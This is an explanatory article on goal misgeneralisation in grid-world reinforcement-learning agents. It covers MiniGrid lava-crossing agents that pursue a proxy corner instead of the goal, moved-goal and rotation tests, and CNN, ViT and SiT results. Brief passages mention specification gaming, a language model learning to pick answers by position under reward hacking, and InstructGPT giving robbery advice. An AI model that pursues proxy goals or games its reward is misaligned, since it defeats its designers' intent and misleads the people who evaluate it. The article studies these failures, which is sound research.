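# Goal misgeneralisation in grid-world navigation agents: testing with moved goals and rotated layouts

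## What the tests ask and the terms they use

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained AI agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an aim its designers did not intend. Researchers often study it in small simulated worlds, where they can train an agent on one arrangement, change a single thing and watch what the agent does. One such world is the lava crossing in MiniGrid, a toolkit of simple simulated tasks. The agent moves through a square room made of cells and has to reach a green square in the far corner, crossing rivers of lava that each have one safe gap, according to the Farama Foundation's *Crossing* page. In training, the green square is always in the bottom-right corner. Once the agent gets across nearly every time, a test could move the green square to the top-right and check where the agent goes.

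The agent learned through reinforcement learning. It acts, the program that runs the room returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. One attempt is an episode, which ends when the agent reaches the green square, falls into lava or runs out of time. The total reward of an episode is its return. MiniGrid gives 0 for failure and up to 1 for success, with more for a quicker arrival. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. Here the rule is a neural network and the observation is an image of the room. Any environment built from cells in this way is a grid world, and a level is one specific grid with its walls or lava, start and goal fixed. The position of the lava changes from level to level, but the green square is always in the same place.

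After the move, the agent might cross the lava and step onto the green square in its new place. The reward is given for reaching the green square wherever it is, so this is the intended goal. Or the agent might get through the gaps just as skilfully but stop in the bottom-right corner, where there is now nothing. Reaching that corner is a proxy goal, meaning a different goal that earned about the same reward in training. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent still acts competently in a changed environment but pursues a proxy goal, so that its reward is low. The agent might also walk into the lava or push against a wall until time runs out. This is a capability failure, because the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal.

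MiniGrid gives a return of zero both to an agent that waits in the empty corner and to one that walks into the lava, so a low average return alone cannot show which failure happened.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, produced both failures in a single agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order alongside a partner program that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. The difference between the two failures matters because an agent that competently does the wrong thing can score worse than one that does nothing or moves at random, which here would usually have scored 0 or 1.

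The published definitions differ slightly. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) say that a policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and a statistical comparison favours reading its movements as goal-directed. Shah and colleagues add that the model must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough for it to succeed. Suppose an agent never learned to move upwards, because no training level required it, and so ends up at the bottom of the room. Under the added condition, this failure may be a missing skill rather than a misgeneralised goal. The stricter definition seems better for a test that moves the goal, since a new position can require movements that the old one did not.

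*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define what counts as low reward. This matters little in the lava grid, because a good crossing earns close to 1 and a failed one earns exactly 0. It matters more where an agent heading for the wrong place can reach the right one by accident. A tester then has to work out how often a policy that ignores the goal would reach it anyway, and compare the agent's success rate with that.

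### Why the training reward cannot settle it

If the program that trains the lava-crossing agent were changed to reward reaching the bottom-right cell instead of the green square, it would still produce a network with identical weights. This assumes that everything else stays the same, including the seed, the number that fixes the random choices of a training run. The green square is in the bottom-right cell on every training level, so every episode would end at the same step with the same reward, and the training algorithm would make the same adjustments. Training therefore could not have favoured "reach the green square" over "reach the bottom-right corner".

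Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state a more general version. Write $R$ for the intended goal, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy goal, and $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect on level $\theta$ when $R$ is the goal that pays. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

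that is, if every policy that does as well as possible at the proxy also does as well as possible at the intended goal. Such a level never provides a training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. The inclusion runs in one direction only, because the worry is whether training discourages the proxy, and not whether it discourages the goal. A *distinguishing* level is one in which pursuing the proxy earns less of the intended reward than is possible. Moving the green square to the top-right turns a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, and the test consists of little more than that.

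An agent can learn a proxy that matches the intended goal only imperfectly in training. Shah and colleagues built a grid world in which an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points but destroy monsters. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, during which monsters are nearly always present and collecting shields is useful. When they ran it for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on the longer episodes. Training contained the information needed to tell the two aims apart, since only apples earned points, but a preference for shields did well enough in 25 steps that training did not remove it.

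Shah and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation in terms of two settings of a network's parameters that both perform well in training but behave differently afterwards. Since the reward does not determine which setting training finds, the outcome depends on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on inductive bias, the tendency of a given network design and training algorithm to settle on some solutions more readily than others.

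The lava crossing gives some evidence for this. Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara (2024), in *SiT*, trained several networks on the same kinds of level with the same reward. One was a small convolutional network, a standard design for images. Another was a transformer they designed so that rotating the whole image leaves its internal summary of the scene unchanged. On the easier training levels, the convolutional network had an average return of 0.96 and the transformer 0.94. When the green square was in the top-right corner, the convolutional network fell to 0.08 and the transformer to 0.71. We cannot tell from returns alone whether the convolutional agent went to the old corner or died on the way. The 0.71 also doesn't show that the transformer had learned to reach the green square wherever it is, because it earned only about a quarter of the maximum return when the square was placed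 at random. Still, the two networks performed similarly in training and very differently once the square moved, and the reward cannot explain the difference because it was the same for both.

Work on coloured objects in mazes supports the same conclusion. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. Agents trained on one object tended to prefer objects of the same shape over objects of the same colour. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour instead: an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both teams trained on images of mazes with the same algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, so the difference must come from finer details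 of the set-up. Training history also affects preferences. When Brown and Young trained agents on two objects in turn, preferences from the first stage survived the second, and where the objects shared a feature, reversing the order could change the final preferences considerably.

### Two conditions, and why they are not enough

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralisation. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not in the test.

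Without the variety, agents tend to memorise a sequence of moves. An agent that has only seen one lava grid can succeed by repeating "four right, three down, four right", but it fails when anything changes. That is a capability failure and gives no evidence about the agent's goal. A proxy is needed because the agent earned high reward in training, so whatever it was pursuing must have correlated with the intended goal there. If that correlation also held in the test, the reward would not drop.

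The lava crossing plausibly meets both conditions. The rivers and gaps vary, which teaches the agent to cross lava in general, and the green square is always in the corner until the tester separates the two. These conditions make it possible for the agent to learn the wrong goal, but it may still learn to look for green.

Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost any real task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. They think the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, and they expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the goal. A proxy may be easier because it depends on simpler features, as a fixed corner perhaps does, or because it occurs more often. In their example of the second case, an agent rewarded only for opening chests learned to hoard keys in an environment where keys were scarce. They expect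 this as a general tendency, which is not enough to predict what a given network will learn. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to show the failure and so provide little information about how often agents learn the wrong goal in practice.

### How this differs from a badly specified reward

A badly written reward can send an agent to the same empty corner. Suppose the designer assumed that the green square would never move and wrote code that rewards the agent for reaching the bottom-right cell. After the square moved, the agent would go to that cell and receive the full reward. This is reward misspecification, and an agent's exploitation of such a flaw is usually called specification gaming. Langosco and colleagues distinguish misspecification from goal misgeneralisation by how the agent scores. Unwanted behaviour scores highly under a misspecified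 reward, whereas an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores poorly on the reward used to train it. Shah and colleagues say that the feedback is incorrect in specification gaming, while in goal misgeneralisation it is correct but compatible with several goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same two categories and calls them goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

A designer who notices the faulty line can correct it so that it rewards reaching the green square, but if the square stays in the corner throughout training, training still produces the same agent. Getting a different agent requires different levels, a different network or a different training method.

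In a grid world, anyone can read the reward code and see which of the two failures has occurred. This is harder to tell in larger systems. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. It might have learned to be informative even when the information could do harm, which OpenAI did not intend. But the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may well have rewarded such answers, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

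### Where the idea and the name come from

Langosco and colleagues trace informal discussion of the problem back to at least 2016 and name two works from 2019 as perhaps the first to distinguish it explicitly from a loss of skill. That year, in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger proposed training an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it where they differ. ("Inner alignment" is the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective that trained it.) He soon followed this with a maze that always has a green arrow at its end in training, but has the arrow elsewhere in testing. This reverses the roles in the lava crossing, since the end of the maze is the intended goal and the arrow is the proxy. Langosco and colleagues adapted the idea to a maze with cheese always in the upper right corner, where the agent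 learned to go to the corner, and published it with two other games as the first empirical demonstrations. In the best known of these, CoinRun, an agent trained with a coin always at the right-hand end of the level ran on to the end when the coin was elsewhere. An early version of their paper called the problem "objective robustness failure". The present name came from Rohin Shah, whose paper with colleagues extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. One of its examples is Gopher, a large language model that was shown ten worked sums, each with exactly two unknown quantities to ask the user about. For 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it output the question "What's 6?" before answering. A problem similar to the fixed corner has since appeared in language-model training. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct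 option in the training questions was always A, and the model learned to choose answers by position.

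## Choosing the grid and the changes to make to it

The lava crossing suits a moved-goal test because its lava varies between levels while its goal stays in the same place. Its exact rules determine whether the agent can reach a moved goal, how much return a good agent can earn, and whether rotating a level changes anything for the agent.

### The rules of LavaCrossing

MiniGrid has four standard versions of the task, which the Farama Foundation calls S9N1, S9N2, S9N3 and S11N5. The number after S is the width and height of the room in cells, and the number after N is the number of lava rivers. The outermost ring of cells is wall, so a 9 × 9 room has a 7 × 7 interior. We write positions in this interior as (column, row), counting from the top left. The agent starts at (1, 1) facing right, and the green square is at (7, 7).

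Each river crosses the whole room, horizontally or vertically. In the 9 × 9 room, MiniGrid's code places rivers only in the second, fourth and sixth rows and columns, so the corners never contain lava, and it positions the gaps so that a path leads from the start to the goal. A single river can go in 6 places and its gap in 7, which makes 42 possible levels, so an agent that trains on random S9N1 levels will soon have seen all of them. Counting the same way gives 456 levels with two rivers and 1,576 with three.

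Only three of MiniGrid's seven actions do anything here: turn left, turn right and move forward. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes the default observation as an image, a number for the direction the agent faces and a text stating the task. In the crossing tasks the image covers only 7 × 7 cells. According to *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the agent is in the middle of the bottom row and faces the top of the image, so it sees six cells ahead and three to each side.

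This partial view complicates a moved-goal test, because moving the goal can also change when the agent first sees it. At the start of a 9 × 9 level, the agent sees only the top four rows, so the goal in the bottom-right corner is out of view. A goal in the top-right corner would be six cells ahead and visible at once, since lava doesn't block the view. *Grid-to-Graph* (Jiang, Minervini and colleagues, 2021) and the work by Weissenbacher and colleagues both give the network a view of the whole room, which removes this difference.

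An agent that reaches the goal receives

$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}.$$

*Blockwise Sequential Model Learning for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a maximum of 324 steps in the 9 × 9 room and 484 in the 11 × 11 room, which is four steps for every cell, including walls.

In a level with one vertical river in column 4 and a gap at (4, 4), one shortest path is to go forward two cells, turn right, go forward three, turn left, go forward four, turn right and go forward three. This takes 12 moves and 3 turns, so the return is 1 − 0.9 × 15/324, or about 0.958. If the agent could move in any direction without turning, it would need only 12 steps and its return would be about 0.967. The convolutional network's average return of 0.96 in training was therefore close to the maximum.

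An agent that succeeds on the last step still earns 0.1, but a competent agent finishes much sooner. With up to three rivers in the 9 × 9 room, the shortest path takes at most 24 moves, which earns 0.933 if the agent doesn't need to turn. The average return of an agent that takes direct routes is therefore roughly its success rate, so an average of 0.48 means it succeeds in about half of its episodes.

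### Why the lava should vary and the goal should not

Other lava worlds vary more or less than this one. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained agents on a single map with a bridge across the lava, then tested them with the bridge moved by one cell. The agent could step left, right, up or down. It earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each step, and an episode lasted at most 100 steps.

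An agent trained on a single map can memorise a route, which leads into the lava once the bridge moves. Moving the bridge is a useful test of the agent's skill but not of its goal. Leike and colleagues call this a robustness problem, meaning that the reward the agent receives is also what its designers want, and the two learning algorithms they tried struggled to get the maximum return in environments of this kind. A moved-goal test is a robustness problem in the same sense.

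Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, varied much more. Each 5 × 5 grid contains one lava cell and one goal cell, whose positions differ from grid to grid. The agent gets 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on lava and 0 if it does neither within 50 steps. In one version it sees the whole grid, and in another it uncovers the grid through a 3 × 3 window as it moves. The researchers trained agents on one set of grids and tested them on another. An agent can't do well by going to the goal's usual place, because the goal has none, so these grids are a poor choice for studying that mistake. However, their reward is better than MiniGrid's at distinguishing an agent that dies from one that runs out of time.

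In LavaCrossing, a memorised route fails, but heading down and to the right through whatever gaps there are works on every level. Training with random rivers and a fixed goal can therefore teach the agent to go to a particular location instead of seeking the goal.

It is easy to write a rule of this kind that ignores the goal. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) includes a program that a language model wrote for Lava Gap, a related MiniGrid task with a single strip of lava. The prompt gave the agent's starting position (top-left corner, facing east) and the goal's position (bottom-right corner). The program moves forward until there is lava ahead, sidesteps, and then keeps moving while the way is clear. It checks for lava and free cells but not for the green goal square.

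A designer can also fix the side of the room where the goal appears and randomise its exact cell. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) did this in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using 8 × 8 grids with scattered lava. The agent started at a random point on the left or right edge, and the goal was at a random point on the opposite edge. For the tests, they rotated the design by 90 degrees and varied the amount of lava. An agent could still learn to cross to the opposite side, but it had to look for the goal to know where on that edge to go. LavaCrossing's fixed corner is better for testing whether an agent has learned a place, because it makes that proxy goal easier to learn.

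### Moving only the goal

The top-right and bottom-left corners are the natural places for a moved goal, since the agent starts in the top-left. Moving the goal in MiniGrid takes only a small edit, because the code that builds a level places the goal by its coordinates, but the effect on the level is larger.

Suppose a level has one horizontal river and the goal moves to the top-right corner. The start and the goal are now on the same side of the river. The agent is already facing the goal and can walk six cells straight to it without going near a gap. The move has made the task easier, because every training level required a crossing. If the river is vertical, the agent still has to cross it.

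With two or more rivers, the move can also make a level impossible. A horizontal and a vertical river divide the room into four parts. Each river has one gap, and two gaps can connect only three of the parts. MiniGrid's code always connects the bottom-right part to the start, but the path may run through either of the other two. In half of these levels it runs through the bottom left, and lava then cuts off the top-right corner.

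The code draws the rivers at random, so we can calculate how often each case occurs. The shares below apply equally to a goal in the top-right or bottom-left corner of the 9 × 9 room, with everything else left in place.

| Rivers | No crossing needed | One or more crossings needed | No path to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 5% | 35% | 60% |

Even a perfect agent would fail 30% of the levels with two rivers and 60% of those with three, because those levels are impossible to solve. A tester who didn't know this could mistake the failures for goal misgeneralisation. Weissenbacher and colleagues illustrate their changed goals on levels with one river, where this problem doesn't arise.

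An agent that heads for the old corner can also step on the new goal by accident. In 2 of the 42 levels with one river, it has to. In one of them, the river is in column 6 with its gap in the top row, so the agent comes out of the gap onto the new goal in the top-right corner. In 4 more levels, at least one shortest path to the old corner runs through the new goal. An agent that takes shortest paths and ignores the green square would succeed in between 5% and 14% of the 42 levels. The convolutional network's return of 0.08 with the goal in this corner is no higher than that.

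Placing the goal at random makes accidental success much more common. A level with one river has 42 cells where the goal could go, not counting lava and the start, and a shortest path to the old corner enters 12 of them. If every cell is equally likely, an agent that ignores the goal and takes this path will still step on the goal in 29% of episodes. The transformer that earned about a quarter of the maximum return with random goals could therefore have done so by going to the old corner every time.

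Random goals are also easier to reach on average, because with one river just under half of them are on the agent's own side. Random placement is still a broader test, since it measures whether the agent will go to the green square anywhere in the room, and a high score would be strong evidence that it does. A low or middling score is harder to interpret than one from a fixed corner.

### Rotating the whole layout

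Rotation moves the start, the goal and the lava together, so the path keeps its length and its number of crossings, and a solvable level stays solvable. If the agent does worse after a rotation, it isn't because the level became harder. This is a clear advantage over moving the goal alone, which can change the level's difficulty.

In the 7 × 7 area, a clockwise rotation by 90 degrees takes the cell $(x, y)$ to $(8 - y, x)$. Applying this once, twice or three times gives these positions:

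| Clockwise rotation | Start | Agent faces | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Top left | Right | Bottom right |
| 90° | Top right | Down | Bottom left |
| 180° | Bottom right | Left | Top left |
| 270° | Bottom left | Up | Top right |

When the layout is rotated by 180 degrees, the agent starts in the old goal corner. If it has learned to go to that corner, it has no reason to leave and might push against the wall until time runs out. An agent that cannot navigate from the rotated image might do the same. This rotation is therefore a poor way to tell a proxy goal from a lost skill, although it does show whether the agent can reach the green square from the opposite direction.

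Rotations by 90 and 270 degrees are better because the old corner is empty and some distance from the start, but the agent may have no path to it. The bottom-right corner of a rotated level was the top-right or bottom-left corner before the rotation, so lava cuts it off in 30% of levels with two rivers and 60% of those with three. An agent heading for the old corner would then have to wait on the wrong side of a river or die trying to cross, and either would look like incompetence.

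### What the actions mean

A rotated level can require the same actions as the original or different ones, depending on the controls. MiniGrid's default actions are relative to the agent's heading. In the example level above, the agent went two forward, turned right, went three forward, turned left, went four forward, turned right and went three forward. If the tester rotates the level and the agent's heading together, the same sequence reaches the goal, so an agent that had memorised it would pass.

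The default view makes this worse because it turns with the agent. In a rotated level, the agent receives the same images in the same order, and only the number giving its direction is different. Researchers often give the network only the image, in which case it can't respond to the rotation. The agent will then do as well as before, and the test will provide no information about its goal.

Compass moves, by contrast, take the agent up, down, left or right on the map whichever way it faces. The path in the example is two right, three down, four right, three down. After a clockwise rotation by 90 degrees, it becomes two down, three left, four down, three left. The agent now has to choose different actions, and some of them, such as moving left, may have been of little use in training. On levels with one river, no shortest path goes left or up. A drop in return after rotation might therefore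 come from a missing skill.

The agent's controls matter especially for the transformer of Weissenbacher and colleagues, which treats an image and its rotated copy alike and so tends to choose the same action for both. That action is right if the moves are relative to the agent's heading but wrong if they are compass moves, because a level rotated by 180 degrees then requires left where the original required right. Jiang and colleagues replaced turning with moves "in all four directions", which suggests compass moves. Weissenbacher and colleagues made a similar change but list the moves as left, right, forward and backward. They also chose an image size that kept the direction of the agent's triangle visible, which would matter little unless the moves depended on it. Their moves were therefore probably relative, but a tester who wants to repeat the rotation experiment should check the code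 first.

Mirroring a level changes the actions under both schemes, because a left turn becomes a right turn. If only the picture is rotated, a compass move that used to take the agent up the image takes it sideways, so even an agent that understood the new picture would move in the wrong direction. The agent that got stuck when Shah and colleagues flipped its view had this kind of problem. Rotating the level itself and drawing a new picture of it is a better test of an agent's goal, because "up" still moves the agent up the image.

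### Moving the start and adding rivers

Two further changes leave the goal where it is. The tester can move the start to another corner, so that the agent has to reach the usual goal from an unfamiliar place. An agent that has learned to reach the old corner and one that has learned to reach the green square will both go to the same cell, so this change tests their skill. Adding rivers also tests skill. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on levels with two rivers and tested them on levels with one and three. They also built a version without gaps, where the agent can cross the lava only through a portal. The portal changes the rules of movement as well as the map, so a failure there would be hard to relate to the agent's goal.

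| Change | What it alters | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to another corner | Goal position, path length, crossings needed and sometimes whether a path exists | Start, lava and gaps |
| Goal at random | The same things, by a different amount in each level | Start, lava and gaps |
| Rotation by 90° or 270° | Positions of start, goal and lava, the agent's heading and the compass moves needed | Path length, crossings and the relative moves needed |
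| Rotation by 180° | The same things, with the start now on the old goal corner | Path length, crossings and the relative moves needed |
| Start to another corner | Start position, path length, crossings needed and sometimes whether a path exists | Goal, lava and gaps |
| More rivers | Lava, crossings needed and often path length | Start, goal and the existence of a path |

### The controls a sound test needs

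Before blaming a failure on the moved goal, a tester needs to know how well the agent does on new grids with the goal in its usual place. In experiments by Kenton and colleagues, agents could perform perfectly on the training grids and still step on lava in new ones. With the standard learning algorithm, this happened even after training on 1,000 grids. If the goal had been in a usual place during training and then moved for the test, these failures would have looked like an effect of the move.

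LavaCrossing has so few levels that the tester has to deliberately set some aside for testing. With one river there are only 42, and random training covers them all. MiniGrid's ReseedWrapper, documented in Farama Foundation's *Source code for minigrid.wrappers*, restricts an environment to a fixed list of seeds. But different seeds can produce the same level, so it is safer to compare the grids themselves and remove from training any that also appear in the test. Using two or three rivers gives more levels to divide between training and test, but it also produces the blocked corners described above.

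Moving the start but leaving the goal in its old place helps to rule out a missing skill, if the tester chooses levels that require the agent to move up and left. An agent that starts in the bottom-left corner of a level with a single vertical river may only need to walk right, but if the gap is in the top row, it has to go up six cells, cross and come back down. An agent that starts in the top-right corner has to go left if the level has a single horizontal river with a gap in the left-hand column. If an agent manages both the upward and leftward routes, it can move in the directions that a moved or rotated goal may require. A missing skill is then a less likely reason for it to fail to reach the green square in a new corner.

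Finally, a program should check that every test level has a solution. A search that spreads outwards from the start one cell at a time, avoiding lava, will find the shortest path or show that there is none. Zhao and colleagues chose grids solvable by dynamic programming, which calculates the best achievable return from every position. The tester can remove the impossible levels and divide the agent's return on each remaining level by the best possible return. Running the same search towards the old corner shows whether an agent pursuing the proxy goal could have reached it.

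The search also gives the number of rivers the agent has to cross, so levels that have become too easy can be reported separately. Suppose an agent reaches a top-right goal in half of the levels with one river. It might be crossing lava half the time, or it might be succeeding whenever the goal is straight ahead and failing in all other levels. Separate results for levels with and without a crossing would distinguish these cases. The fairest comparison for levels that need a crossing is with unseen levels that have the goal in its old corner and need the same number of crossings.

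## Training convolutional and transformer baselines, and what they scored

Weissenbacher and colleagues trained three main designs on the same lava-crossing levels: a small convolutional network, a standard vision transformer, and their own transformer with rotation symmetry built in. The designs differ in how they handle position, which matters a great deal once the goal moves.

### How a convolutional network chooses a move

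The convolutional network (CNN) has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. It is based on a network by Jiang and colleagues, who used twelve 3 × 3 filters in each convolutional layer and 128 units in each fully connected layer.

A filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to every 3 × 3 area of the grid. It multiplies the values in each area by its weights and adds the results. One filter might respond strongly to lava with a free cell beside it. Because the weights are the same everywhere, the filter responds to this pattern wherever it occurs, and if the pattern moves one cell to the right, so does the response. Twelve filters produce twelve maps of responses. The second layer applies its own filters to these maps, so each of its responses depends on a 5 × 5 area of the grid.

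The network then flattens the maps into one long list of numbers, and each unit in the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every number. This lets the network use absolute position, because a response to green in the bottom-right corner has a separate weight from the same response in the top-right corner. If the convolutions keep a 9 × 9 grid at its full size, the list has 972 entries and the layer has 972 × 128 = 124,416 weights. Jiang and colleagues' whole network had about 149,000 weights.

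The second fully connected layer combines the results, and the network then gives each move a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. During training, the agent picks its move at random according to these probabilities. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, it always took the most probable move.

This design makes it easy for the network to learn to go to the corner instead of the green square. The green square is in the same place in every training image, so its effect on the fully connected layer is constant and can't help the network choose between moves. The weights for green in other places get little or no training, because training adjusts a weight only when its input is nonzero. A filter that responded only to green would output zero in the top-right corner on every training image. Its weights for that corner would keep their random initial values, so moving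 the green square there would affect the agent's choices arbitrarily. Real filters respond to more than one thing, so the effect is less clear-cut in practice.

Larger networks have the same feature. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) studied Impala-CNN, a 15-layer network popular for agents that play video games. For a 64 × 64 pixel image, 84% of its 626,256 weights are in the layer that takes the flattened maps as input. They replaced the flattening with global average pooling, which reduces each map to a single average. Agents then did better on unseen levels across the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark, with the largest gains in games where the view doesn't follow the agent. Pooling doesn't remove position information completely, because convolutional layers usually add zeros around the edge of the image, and these can indicate where things are.

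Jiang and colleagues had found less benefit from pooling. On five small Atari-like games, they compared a network that pools its maps with a wider CNN that flattens them. The pooled network did better in Breakout, the flattened one did better in Space Invaders, and the two were about even in the other three games. Neither team trained agents with a fixed goal and then moved it, so it remains unclear whether pooling would stop a lava agent from learning to go to the corner. Testing this would take little work, since it changes only one step of the network.

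### How a vision transformer chooses a move

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In the lava experiment, a patch is a single pixel, so a 14 × 14 image gives 196 tokens of 64 numbers each. The network also adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image and collects information from the other tokens.

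Attention layers then pass information between tokens. Each token produces a query, a key and a value. The network compares a token's query with every key, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to take an average of the values:

$$\text{Att}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d$ is the length of a key. For example, the token for the agent's pixel might give most of its weight to nearby lava. After the last layer, the network calculates the probabilities of the moves from the class token alone.

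This formula doesn't depend on where a patch is, so shuffling all the pixels would not change the class token. A ViT therefore needs a positional embedding. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the standard method is to learn a separate vector for each position in the patch grid and add it to the patch there. Weissenbacher and colleagues also trained a transformer that ignores patch order. It could detect how many pixels of each colour there were but not how they were arranged, and its average return was 0.01 on every test, including the training levels.

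Position thus enters a ViT at the beginning, whereas in the CNN it enters after the convolutions. The ViT represents a green pixel in the top-right corner as the sum of a vector for green and a vector for that position. Both occurred in training, but never together. This might make it easier for a ViT than for a flattened CNN to recognise green in a new place, but the design doesn't ensure it.

### Why a rotated grid is a new image to both

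A function $f$ is invariant to a rotation $g$ when $f(gx) = f(x)$ for any image $x$, and equivariant when $f(gx) = g f(x)$. In the lava crossing, a good policy is invariant if moves are relative to the agent's heading and equivariant if they are compass moves.

Neither the CNN nor the ViT has either property built in. A CNN filter that responds to lava above a free cell doesn't respond to lava to the right of one, and the CNN's fully connected layer has different weights for every place. In the ViT, rotating a level moves each pixel to a place with a different positional vector. Both networks would have to learn from examples that a rotated level is the same task, but no training level is rotated.

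### The lava-crossing experiment

Weissenbacher and colleagues trained each network on levels with one and two rivers, which they call easy and medium. The agent had a view of the whole room, drawn as a picture and shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, and could move left, right, forward or backward. Training lasted 20 million steps and used IMPALA, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent gather experience in parallel for one central learner. (Impala-CNN is named after the same 2018 paper but is a network, and this experiment did not use it.)

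The researchers then ran 200 test episodes for each of seven conditions. Two were the kinds of level the agents had trained on, and a third added another river. The fourth rotated the layout by 90 degrees in either direction or by 180 degrees, and gave the average. The other three moved only the goal. The average returns were:

| Test | CNN | ViT | Transformer without positions | SiT, three layers | SiT, two layers |
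|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One river (trained) | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Two rivers (trained) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Three rivers | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Rotated layout | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Goal top right | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Goal bottom left | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Goal at random | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

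SiT stands for symmetry-invariant transformer, the researchers' own design.

The CNN nearly always solved levels with one river and still solved more than half of those with three, which it had never trained on. It almost never reached the goal on rotated layouts.

The CNN scored 0.08 with the goal in another corner, which fits an agent that goes to the old corner and sometimes reaches the goal by accident. Its score of 0.07 with random goals doesn't fit, because such an agent would step on the goal in about 29% of episodes with one river. The researchers may not have placed the goal evenly over the free cells. Or the CNN may no longer have crossed the room competently once the green square moved, which could happen if the changed image was too unfamiliar. To find out, a tester would need to record where the agent went.

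### The ViT never learned the task

The ViT's returns were between 0.15 and 0.25 on every test. It scored higher than the CNN on rotated layouts and moved goals. With the goal in the top-right corner, its return was 91% of what it scored on easy training levels, compared with 8% for the CNN. Taken alone, these comparisons could make the ViT seem more robust.

The ViT's return was only 0.23 on levels with one river, so it failed about three quarters of the easiest levels it had trained on, and its score had little room to fall. Its scores are therefore evidence of neither robustness nor goal misgeneralisation. The CNN scored 0.96 with one river, so a network can do well on these levels. A tester should check that a network does well on the training levels before testing it on changed ones.

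The result is also weak evidence about vision transformers in general, because the researchers hardly tuned this one. They kept the training settings of Jiang and colleagues, who had never trained a ViT, and left out the small fully connected network that normally follows each attention layer. They report that a search over other settings improved the ViT's score by no more than a factor of two, which would raise it from 0.23 to at most 0.46, still far below the CNN's. They give no details of the search.

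Lack of data may be part of the explanation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* notes that ViTs can match or exceed CNNs after pre-training on large collections such as the 14 million images of ImageNet-21K. The lava ViT had no pre-training. Weissenbacher and colleagues suggest that ViTs learn less from each example and need different settings from CNNs, and their other experiments are consistent with this. On four Procgen games, their ViT averaged 5.9% of the achievable score, while a CNN with about a third as many weights averaged 30.4%. But a ViT reached 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, where the network learns from correct answers rather than occasional rewards.

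Weissenbacher and colleagues say that the SiT improves performance on MiniGrid by a factor of three over the ViT. Much of that improvement comes from learning the training task at all. The CNN is a more useful comparison for studying moved goals because it did learn to cross the lava.

### An earlier and stronger CNN

The CNN scored lower here than in the work it came from. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs only on levels with two rivers, for half as many steps, and its average return was 0.960 on one river, 0.958 on two and 0.790 on three. The CNN here scored 0.69 on two rivers and 0.54 on three.

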